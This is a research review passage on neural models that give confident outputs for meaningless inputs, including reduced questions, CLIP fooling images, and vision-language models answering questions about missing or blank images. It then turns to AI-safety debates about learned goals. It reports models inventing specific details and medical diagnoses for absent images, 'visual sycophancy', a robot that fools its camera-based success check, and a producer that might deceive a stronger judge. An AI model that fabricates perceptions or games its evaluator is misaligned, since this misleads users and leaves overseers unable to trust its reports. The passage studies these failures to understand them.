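Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, turned real sentences into rubbish inputs by deleting words one at a time. They defined the importance of a word as the amount by which confidence in the original prediction falls without it:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here y is the model's prediction for the full sentence x, f is the probability the model gives y, and x₋ᵢ is the sentence without its i-th word. Their method, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest fragments, they also tried deleting other unimportant words at each step. Carter and colleagues search for the smallest sufficient set of pixels in much the same way.

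One example uses a paragraph in which John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments", at a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction shortened the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

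The researchers shortened one input in each of three tasks and left the other intact. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. Crowd workers then attempted 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly.

| Task | Shortened input | Average words left | Human accuracy, full | Human accuracy, shortened |
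|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Question | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, follows | Second sentence | 1.5 | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neither | Second sentence | 1.5 | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradicts | Second sentence | 1.5 | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | Question | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The SQuAD figures measure the overlap between the worker's answer and the correct one, and the 1.5-word figure is an average over all of SNLI. By design, the model made the same predictions on the fragments as on the full sentences, and its confidence was about as high. When workers compared a fragment with one of the same length made by random deletion, they preferred each about equally often.

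Feng and colleagues conclude that the fragments don't contain enough information to support any label. This conclusion fits SQuAD and VQA better than SNLI, where people choosing among three options still recognized 61% of the contradictions. Earlier work had shown that the second sentences in SNLI contain clues to the right label by themselves, so a fragment may retain some of those clues.

In another example, a paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. A reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model kept giving the right answer with a confidence of about 0.9.

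With the question reduced to the word "did", the model must have chosen "Colorado Springs experiments" mainly from the paragraph, which was still there. This is evidence that it can largely ignore the question. But the researchers report similar results for sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where the shortened text is the only input. In those tasks, either the few remaining words were enough to produce a confident label, or the model gave a label it already favoured.

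Input reduction worked about as well on versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training, so the effect was not specific to overtrained networks. It also appeared in a network with a different architecture, which made the same prediction for 81.3% of the 150 SNLI fragments it was given.

They also fine-tuned the models to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when given a fragment, much as Hein and colleagues' training did for noise images. Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed. The shortest SQuAD questions that preserved the model's answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on them rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. The search now shortened the Tesla question only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened sentences had no such effect, so examples found by a search worked better than random ones, as with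 ACET. But here too, the test used the same kind of search as the training.

### One image that matches ten paintings

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. One network converts an image x into a vector g(x), another converts a caption c into a vector f(c), and the match between them is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(c) \rVert}$$

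A score of 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 would mean that the image and caption are unrelated. But even a well-chosen caption scores only about 0.3, because CLIP places images and captions in different parts of the vector space, a separation known as the modality gap.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that an image unlike any real one might score above 0.3, and for many captions at once. They searched for a single image that matched the titles of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*, by maximizing the lowest of its ten scores:

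$$\max_x \; \min_{k} \; s(x, c_k)$$

They tried three kinds of search. The first followed the gradient from a random image for 1,000 steps. The second needed no access to CLIP's weights. It ran 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each to evolve the 7,056 numbers that an image decoder turns into a picture. The third altered an existing picture within a limited range.

| Image | Scores for the ten titles | Score for "random noise image" |
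|---|---|---|
| The painting that belongs to each title | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Plain random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient search from a random image | 0.54 to 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32 to 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Altered existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.22 |

The image from the gradient search is unrecognizable, yet it scores far higher for the title "Mona Lisa" than the painting itself does. If someone added it to a collection, a search for any of the ten titles would return it first. It would probably also rank highly for related titles, because images of this kind scored well on similar captions that the gradient search had not used.

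One image can match ten different captions because its vector can point partly toward all of them. If the ten caption vectors were at right angles to one another, a vector midway between them would have a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with each, which is already as high as the score of a typical painting with its own title. If the captions point in somewhat similar directions, the shared score can be higher, and an average cosine of just over 0.2 between them is enough to allow 0.54. No real picture shows the content of ten paintings, so training on real pictures never taught CLIP to keep image vectors away from this direction. Freiberger and colleagues also report that narrowing the modality gap made their images less effective.

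In this test, CLIP gave plain noise a low score on every title and 0.28 on the caption that described it correctly. But the published CLIP models multiply the scores by about 100 before applying softmax, so if the ten titles are the only options, the rounded scores give plain noise a confidence of about 0.78 in "Mona Lisa". Adding "random noise image" as an eleventh option moves more than 99.9% of the probability to that caption. A classifier built from CLIP can therefore have a useful "none of the above" class without retraining, at least for inputs that someone thought to describe.

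CLIP receives no question, so its high scores for the images found by search must come from the images. It misclassifies them, as AlexNet misclassified the patterns evolved in 2014.

### Misreading an image or ignoring it

A vision-language model writes an answer to a question about an image, so it can write that the image is blank or that it can't tell, which a softmax over fixed classes doesn't allow. Researchers therefore usually measure how often the model gives a definite answer when it should decline. In these studies, "confident" mostly means that the wording expresses no doubt, rather than that the model gives the answer a high probability.

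Suppose someone shows such a model television static, asks what breed the dog is, and gets the answer "golden retriever". The model may have found something in the static that resembles a golden retriever, or it may have ignored the static and named a common breed because the question mentions a dog. Better training on unusual images would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

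One way to tell whether a model ignores an image or misreads it is to change the image and keep the question. A model that ignores the image should give the same answer for static, a grey rectangle and no image, while a model that mistakes static for a dog should answer differently when the static is removed.

### Answers to questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions about images as text only, with no image attached. They use the term "mirage" for an answer that describes the missing image and expresses no uncertainty about it. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "Identify the bird species in this photograph", in 20 categories. They used another model, GPT-5, to check whether each answer mentioned that the image was missing or expressed any doubt.

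All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, rather than declining or expressing doubt. When the prompt also told them to base statements on the visual evidence, an instruction common in benchmark tests, most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. These figures come from tests through the models' APIs. In the companies' chat products, the models acknowledged the missing image more often, unless the prompt stated that there was an attachment. The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

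Some of the answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described the cells.

The models had no image to misread, but their answers don't show that they would ignore an image if they had one. The questions also presuppose an image, so part of the failure is accepting a false premise.

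Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that falsely listed an attached image. The model sometimes declined or reported a normal result, but overall it more often named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. Each answer sounded certain, yet the diagnosis changed between attempts. The model's uncertainty showed in how much its answers varied, not in their wording, so asking the same question several times could expose many diagnoses based on no image.

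The researchers also tested models on published benchmarks with the images removed. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 44% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images and 61.5% with them, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. By the paper's own counts, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 32% to 69% on MicroVQA when the images were added, and from 38% to 78% on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark. These results contradict the paper's statement that accuracy without images always exceeded the improvement from adding them.

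Even so, many answers can clearly be guessed from the questions alone. A small language model that can't process images, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that a model works differently when it treats an image as present than when it has been told to guess. But the added instruction also asked for a reason, so acknowledging the missing image was not the only difference between the two prompts.

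### Signs of an invented image

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can ignore an image. It can answer from patterns in the question (textual bias), or it can form an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answer from that (a spurious image).

They looked for traces of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while a real image was present. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the image. They labelled the answer with the image a mirage if the two answers agreed and had similar wording, and a non-mirage if the model declined to answer without the image. The test is imperfect because a model can use an image properly and still reach the same answer it would have guessed.

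They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict these labels. They used pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image that had led to opposite labels, to keep the probes from relying on the topic. Linear probes on the models' main internal representation were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given only the text was right 58% to 67% of the time for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. So the activations contain some information about mirages beyond the wording, though in some cases very little.

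Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97% accuracy for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, a benchmark of questions about radiology images. Much of that accuracy follows from the method, because the labels come from comparing the model's answers with and without the image, and the researchers recorded the activations while the model processed those same answers.

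The case for spurious images rests on differences between benchmarks. For VQA-RAD, another model judged that 98% of the questions behind mirages could not be answered without the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems. The researchers also measured how much the text of a question raises the log-probability of the correct answer a*, compared with an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

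$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, equivalent to the question making the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that Ovis could not have been relying on the text in VQA-RAD and must have invented visual content.

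Many VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so a simpler explanation could be that a model tends to answer "yes" to any question about whether a scan shows something. The researchers' definition would count that as a mirage, even though the model would not have invented an image. They describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis based on correlations. A better test would be to change the supposed image representation and check whether the answer changes.

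### Black frames and noise frames

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced the input image with a black frame or Gaussian noise. They asked nine open models 1,000 questions about object positions, object counts, general knowledge and whether an object was present. The last two columns show how often each model gave a definite answer instead of declining or reporting a problem with the image.

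| Model | Accuracy with the real image | Answered with a black frame | Answered with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9% | 45.8% | 57.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0% | 76.6% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% | 17.6% |
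| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% | 52.3% |

On average, the models declined to answer for 53% of the black frames and 62% of the noise frames. But they varied widely. Qwen3-VL-32B almost always declined and Molmo2-4B almost never did, although their accuracy on real images differed by less than five points. The figures may somewhat overstate the problem, because about a third of the questions ask whether an object is present, and "no" is a correct answer for a black frame.

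A black frame contains almost nothing to misread, so the models' many answers to it must come largely from the question. Six of the nine models answered less often with noise than with black, the opposite of what we would expect if they also tended to read objects into noise. The three that answered more often with noise may have misread it, or they may have been worse at recognizing noise as a faulty image. Comparing each model's answers to the two frames would help to decide, since a model that uses only the question should give the same answer to both.

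Hong and Quan used the models' probabilities to examine what happened before each answer. Their first measure is how much more likely a statement such as "The image is completely black" becomes when a black frame replaces the photograph:

$$\text{LAD} = \max_a \left[ S(a \mid \text{black}, q) - S(a \mid \text{photo}, q) \right]$$

S is the average log-probability per token of the statement a, given the image and the question q. A value of 1.5 on the first measure means that each token became about 4.5 times as likely on average, and the researchers treated higher values as a sign that the model had detected the black frame. The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with the photograph and with the black frame. A low value means that changing the image had little effect on the output probabilities.

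The nine models gave 4,190 definite answers to black frames. In 12% of these cases, the first measure was below the threshold. In another 28%, the model had detected the black frame, but its output probabilities barely depended on the image. In the remaining 60%, the model had detected the frame and its probabilities had changed, but it still answered. Hong and Quan call this visual sycophancy, because the model gives the kind of answer a user would expect. Two people who examined a sample of these answers agreed that 20 out of 25 contained no sign that the image was blank.

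These categories don't neatly separate models that ignore an image from models that use it. In the group where the image supposedly made little difference, the two people judged that the final answer had changed or disappeared in 49% of cases, whereas a model that ignored the image completely would have kept its answer.

The researchers also trained probes to distinguish black frames from photographs using the models' activations. The probes were at least 99% accurate for all nine models, including those that almost always answered. The activations therefore contained information about whether the image was missing, but this doesn't show that the models used it when choosing their answers.

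Larger models were not reliably better. The 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 gave a definite answer to 45.8% of black frames, and the 90-billion-parameter version to 76.4%. The large improvement came between generations, from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training caused this, but they can't separate it from other changes. When they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by rewarding its answers to real images over its answers to black frames, the share of black frames it answered definitely rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

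Earlier versions of the paper reported that visual sycophancy made up 76% of all cases and that refusals had disappeared. Those versions had counted many explicit refusals as invented answers. The corrected figures are 28% for visual sycophancy and 48% for refusals.

### Driving decisions from grey and noise frames

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, ran a fuller comparison of static, a blank image and no image. They showed models 144 overhead views of a simulated road and asked for one of five actions: stop, slow, straight, left or right. They then repeated each request with the image removed or replaced by a grey rectangle, random pixels or a different scene. They also sent every real image twice to measure how often a model gave different answers to the same image.

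Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "stop" all 432 times it was given a grey rectangle, a noise image or no image. With real images, its choice varied with the distance to the car ahead, which was a median of 5 metres for "stop", 27 metres for "slow" and 33 metres for "left". It made the same choice for noise as for no image, so there is no reason to think it detected an obstacle in the noise.

MiniCPM-V-4.5 also chose "stop" for all three kinds of missing scene, but it chose "slow" for 142 of the 144 real ones, so it could tell a road from a non-road but little else. Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner chose "slow" for a grey rectangle and "stop" for noise. The different answers show that it processed the noise, and the experiment can't rule out that it mistook the noise for an obstacle.

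SmolVLM, a much smaller model, chose the same action as it did for the real road 90% of the time when given a grey rectangle, but only 10% of the time when given no image. The image's content had little effect on its choice, as long as there was an image.

Kimi-K3, one of the newest models in the study, chose actions that were close to random with respect to the image, at least with the settings the researchers used to make it answer in the required format. When it received the same real image twice, it gave the same action only 21% of the time. Its action for a grey rectangle matched its action for the real road 23% of the time. Without the repeated requests, that low match rate would have made it look as if the model's choices depended on the image.

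The instructions gave the models no explicit way to decline, and "stop" was the closest of the five actions to declining. Stopping for noise is sensible, but a model may also do so because it stops for nearly everything. In a separate test, Gemma 4 steered a simulated rover by giving instructions to a second program, which carried them out. Gemma 4 chose "stop" at all 5,000 steps with blank images and at 82% of steps with real ones.

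Driving scores did not reveal whether a model was using the image. A policy that always chose "slow", without any image, travelled farther in the simulator than a scripted controller that knew the true positions of the other cars, and it crashed in 3% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the controller. A model that does use the image can still use it incorrectly. When the researchers flipped the road left to right, Qwen2.5-VL-72B did not switch to "right" in any of the 50 scenes where it had chosen "left".

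## What the results were taken to show about learned goals, 2016 to 2026

Some AI safety researchers saw the results on noise and fooling images as a warning about learned goals. Engineers may want to use examples to tell a machine what to make or do, and the machine would then have to act in cases the examples didn't cover. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited Goodfellow and colleagues' paper as evidence that an ordinary classifier would be a poor guide in such cases.

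### From a few examples to a strange product

The training loss depends only on the training examples, so it doesn't determine what else belongs to a concept. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits these examples, but so do "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". A learner that prefers the simplest rule will choose "odd numbers", which covers infinitely many numbers, while the narrower rules cover only nine and seven.

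A learned concept causes trouble when a system searches everything the concept covers. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, engineers show a system detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. The engineers would want a fairly average one, but the system might make an extremely tiny one because it is cheaper and easier to produce. The tiny screwdriver would fit the learned concept but not what the engineers meant.

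A search can move far from the training examples by maximizing the classifier's score, as Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search did. It can also minimize something else, such as cost, while requiring only that the classifier accept the result. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values. The tiny screwdriver is an example. The classifier only has to be confident enough to accept it, even if it is more confident in an ordinary screwdriver.

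The evidence from image classifiers supports the argument, but fooling images support it better than the adversarial examples that Taylor and colleagues emphasize. Adversarial examples are real images with small changes, whereas a machine that designs screwdrivers could start from anything. The search that makes fooling images can likewise move to any image with a high score. Goodfellow and colleagues' paper also contains an example, in which a single gradient step turned noise into images that the classifier confidently labeled as airplanes or trucks.

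Those searches all changed pixels, but a machine that makes things has to work with real materials. A comment on the Arbital page describes a case with a physical robot, which the commenter had heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had shown a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then trained it to do something it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared to be in the slot in the camera images. Adding information about the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

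The story is secondhand, but in it a search again met a learned criterion without achieving the intended goal. The robot used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues had expected this method to have much the same weakness as a classifier, because by default it also learns a simple separation between good and bad examples.

### Whether the simplest boundary has to be open

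Not all learned boundaries extend without limit. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network gave no confident labels to noise, although such networks miss more real examples. Even a ReLU network can assign distant inputs to a rubbish class without contradicting Theorem 3.1.

Which boundary is simplest therefore depends on what the learner is built from. For example, a flat boundary is simple for a network of linear units, while a sphere is simple for one made of RBF units. A reader of the Arbital page raised a similar doubt about the numbers, suggesting that four examples are too few to justify using the definition of a prime. The argument is strongest for networks built mostly from linear parts, but most successful image classifiers have been built that way.

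### Penalizing the volume of a class

If training leaves a class too large, one remedy is to make size part of the loss. The essay *Open-Category Classification* proposes a classifier that can answer "unknown" and that pays a penalty for the share of the input space it assigns to any known class. For a training example x with label y, the loss is

$$L(y, f_\theta(x)) + R(\theta) + V(f_\theta)$$

where L is the ordinary loss, R penalizes complicated functions, and V grows with the volume of the known classes. V pulls the boundary inwards, while R keeps it from shrinking into a contorted shape that contains only the training examples. If a few examples lie far from the rest, the classifier may give them up to save volume. As more examples like them arrive, the ordinary loss pushes the boundary out to include them.

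The three terms have to be added. A reader of the essay first suggested multiplying the loss by the volume, then noticed that a classifier could make that product zero by labeling every input unknown.

The volume of inputs that a class covers is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests. If a tree labels a one-pixel image "cat" when its grey value is between 100 and 149, and "unknown" otherwise, the cat class covers 50 of the 256 possible values, or 19.5%. Nobody can check every possible input to a neural network that classifies ordinary images, because even greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, number about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

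Random sampling doesn't help much either. A class that filled only one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of that space would still contain about 10¹⁷⁸⁸ images, but any feasible random sample would probably miss them all. By the essay's own account, sampling could show little more than whether a class extends indefinitely.

Its preferred approach uses an autoencoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers and measures volume in the space of those lists. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 50 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius contains 99.5% of the volume. So it would be enough to find the outer surface of the known classes by testing points from the outside inwards. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten test points per dimension, 50 dimensions would require roughly 10⁴⁹ tests. The compressed space also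 has to keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones, and Taylor and colleagues had already warned that an autoencoder might have adversarial examples of its own.

Volume may also be the wrong measure when a search will use the concept, because a search can go wrong by finding a single bad point, however little space such points fill. Static that AlexNet labels confidently seems to be rare, but Gupta and colleagues' search found it for nearly every class. A volume penalty might have made such images even rarer without removing them. The essay suggests testing the idea first on an input space small enough to measure completely, but reports no such test.

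### Odd cases close to the examples

A closed boundary excludes strange things only if they are far from the training examples in the properties the system measures. In photographs cropped to fit the object, a tiny screwdriver may look exactly like an ordinary one. A detailed scan would record its size, but size would be only one of many properties, so a tiny screwdriver with the usual shape might still count as similar.

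A clearer case is an Arbital example in which someone shows a system 20 burritos and asks for another. The new burrito should not be poisonous, but an amount of botulinum toxin too small to show in a photograph could make it deadly. Methods such as CCU, which lower confidence where familiar inputs are rare, would leave confidence high for a poisoned burrito because it looks like the burritos in the training data. Kang and colleagues' finding that confidence usually falls on unfamiliar images doesn't help, for the same reason.

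Engineers could include poisoned burritos as negative examples, but they would have to think of every poison. Conservative concepts rely on the hope that a burrito similar enough to the 20 safe ones will also be safe, which requires similarity in ingredients and preparation as well as appearance. Arbital therefore pairs conservative concepts with conservative planning, in which the system would favor cooking the burrito in the usual way over assembling it with some new technology.

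An old story about tanks illustrates how training data can be ambiguous even for ordinary inputs. In Taylor and colleagues' retelling, the US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it worked suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect brightness. It would therefore mislabel a Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day, even though such a photo is not far from the training data by any ordinary measure. Taylor and colleagues call the story a parable, but they also report a similar case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and the classifier had relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides.

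Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive, which would also cover this kind of ambiguity. Given the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, the rules "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" all accept 7, 11 and 17 but disagree about 9 and 23, so a system could offer 7 and ask about 9. However, the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" also fits the examples, and a system that had to satisfy it too could never offer a new number. The definition therefore works only with a sensible set of candidate rules, and Taylor and colleagues say they don't know whether "conservative concept" is a natural category.

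### The thing most likely to be a burrito

Weighting the candidate rules by probability avoids this deadlock. In a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed taking a probability distribution over what it means to be a burrito and producing the thing most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like thing.

Suppose the rule "odd numbers" has a 50% probability, the two range-limited rules have 20% each, and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" has 10%. Then 7 has a 90% chance of belonging to the category, 9 has a 70% chance and 23 has a 50% chance. If the system has to name a new number, it will choose 7, 11 or 17, all of which are reasonable.

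Yudkowsky doubted that this would always work. He replied to Christiano that if the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh, the system might maximize the probability by removing every trace of staleness, or by going further in that direction than any real burrito. Its hypotheses might include the possibility that a burrito can be too fresh, but he saw no guarantee of that. He also imagined a system that had learned how people judge burritos and produced a weird object whose appearance made them completely certain.

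The number example works because half of the probability belongs to rules with an upper limit. Kristiadi and colleagues averaged over uncertain weights, but all the networks they averaged extended their classes indefinitely, so the averaged confidence levelled off far from the data, sometimes very close to 1. Christiano said that his approach depends on having a good distribution over what a burrito is.

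### Making faces and judging them

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used images to argue that learned goals may be safer than this suggests. She was replying to Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are fragile because leaving out one component could ruin the result. If boredom were left out, for example, the future that ranked best might repeat a single perfect moment forever. Grace pointed out that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical. But a website that generates faces with a neural network almost never leaves out the nose. People forget parts when they write a description from memory, whereas a network that learns from data makes different and usually smaller errors.

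Realistic generated faces are good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept in detail, but an image generator doesn't search for the image with the highest face score. It turns random numbers into an image that could have come from its training set. A system that pursues a goal compares possible results and picks the one that scores best, so its concept has to be accurate even for results selected for their high scores. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this objection to the comparison between learning faces and learning goals, arguing that a function can be right about almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones.

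The red and blue clusters from the first section show how different these requests are. A generator of red points usually returns something within a few units of the cluster's centre at (2, 0), which is the most likely red point. But a search for the highest confidence in red keeps moving right indefinitely. Confidence estimates p(red | x), while a generator draws from p(x | red). Christiano's proposal to make the thing most likely to be a burrito maximises p(burrito | x), so it isn't the same as generating a typical burrito.

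Asking for the most likely instance can also give odd results. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are so many of those that all heads will practically never occur. Similarly, the most likely essay according to a language model may be a single word. Drawing an essay at random avoids this problem but doesn't ensure that the essay is good.

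Image generators can combine the two approaches by steering towards a high score while staying close to realistic images. In the red and blue example, this means maximizing

$$2x + \beta \log p(x, y \mid \text{red})$$

where 2x is the classifier's logit for red and β sets the weight on staying typical. The maximum is at x = 2 + 2/β and y = 0. With β = 1, the result is (4, 0), and about one red example in seven lies at least that far from the centre. With β = 0.1, it is (22, 0), which is nowhere near any red example. A system can therefore use a flawed score safely if it puts enough weight on typicality and has a good estimate of what is typical. The cost is that it will rarely produce anything much better than its examples, which may be why someone wanted to use a search.

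The website Grace mentions uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Taylor and colleagues had considered this method for making screwdrivers. They worried that for complex objects, telling a copy from an original might be much easier than making a good copy. If the system lacked the exact shades of paint used in the examples, for instance, the second network could reject every screwdriver the system made.

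### Whether a judge can withstand a search

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes comments from a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing functions with "weird squiggles" that a powerful search could find, and thought more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano thought a large enough network with enough data would probably become robust through adversarial training, which trains a network on the inputs that an attack finds.

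*Ironing Out the Squiggles* considers later experiments mildly encouraging for Christiano's view. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small changes to images, then searched for larger changes that would alter the classifiers' labels. These changes measured up to 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds tended to change their answers too, whereas random changes of the same size did not affect people's answers. So the changes found by the search were meaningful to people as well as effective on the classifiers.

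However, the search had to stay fairly close to a real photograph, while a system looking for the best possible result might start anywhere, as the search for fooling images does. Carter and colleagues found that a network trained to withstand adversarial examples was still confident on a few scattered pixels, so robustness near photographs doesn't imply that a network is confident only near them. Small, well-chosen changes can also mislead people, which matters if a person is the final judge.

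Another option is to keep evaluating the system's outputs while it learns, instead of training an evaluator once and relying on it. A later comment in the discussion on Arbital proposes defining a burrito as whatever an evaluator would accept given enough time. This would push the learner to produce things that are definitely burritos, without any special work on conservative concepts. If the evaluator checked only 1% of the products, each check could use 50 times as much computation as making the burrito, and evaluation would increase total computation by only 50%.

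The evaluator could also examine the producer's computations and judge the steps of a plan before the producer carried them out. But it could still miss a poison that its designers didn't know about. The commenter said the biggest open problem for the approach was the risk that a producer might deceive a stronger judge.

### Goals as targets and as filters

Yudkowsky still holds that learned goals fail in the highest-scoring cases. He expects a system to get parts of a goal roughly right in training, but "their max outside the training distribution is way different from where you hoped". The philosopher Carlsmith quotes this remark in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, accepts that a slightly wrong goal may lead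 to terrible results if a system optimizes it hard enough, but he argues that safety mostly requires something easier than getting the goal exactly right.

He distinguishes recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph from making the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers often do the first well enough to be useful, even though adversarial examples show that their concept of a cat differs from ours. A system's concept of honesty or of following instructions could work similarly. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. If an AI system used its concepts as filters like this, the concepts might not need to withstand a search for the highest score.

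Carlsmith is less certain how to identify a system's most cat-like image. Current systems draw reasonable pictures when asked for one, but he leans towards a gradient search for the input that a network scores highest. A system asked to draw may not produce that input, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. The fooling images are evidence from searching for high-scoring inputs, and Grace's faces are closer to evidence from asking a system to draw.

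A system can still select inputs that a filter gets wrong, even if it is searching for something other than a high score from the filter. Suppose a system considers 10,000 acceptable plans for making money and a million harmful ones. Its filter passes every acceptable plan and wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, leaving 10,000 acceptable plans and 1,000 harmful ones. A random choice among these would be harmful about 9% of the time. But if the harmful plans are all more profitable than the acceptable ones, a system that picks the most profitable plan will choose a harmful one every time. The tiny screwdriver raises the same difficulty, because a search for low cost can also find the filter's mistakes.

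Carlsmith acknowledges that small errors in a concept are dangerous when the concept has to restrain a separate drive towards some outcome. He thinks the danger may be smaller if the system pursues the outcome only because someone instructed it to. A flaw in how it follows instructions might then also weaken its pursuit of the outcome, making it less useful but not necessarily harmful. He also expects that limits on what the system can do will leave fewer harmful plans available to it.

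The comparison with unfamiliar cats also depends on what the filter has to recognize. A classifier with a cat class has a correct label for an unfamiliar cat, but a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds has none for a raccoon. Recognizing known kinds of misconduct in new settings is like labeling the unfamiliar cat. Rejecting everything except approved kinds of action is like rejecting the raccoon, a task that a confidence threshold handled poorly in Tang and colleagues' ImageNet measurements.
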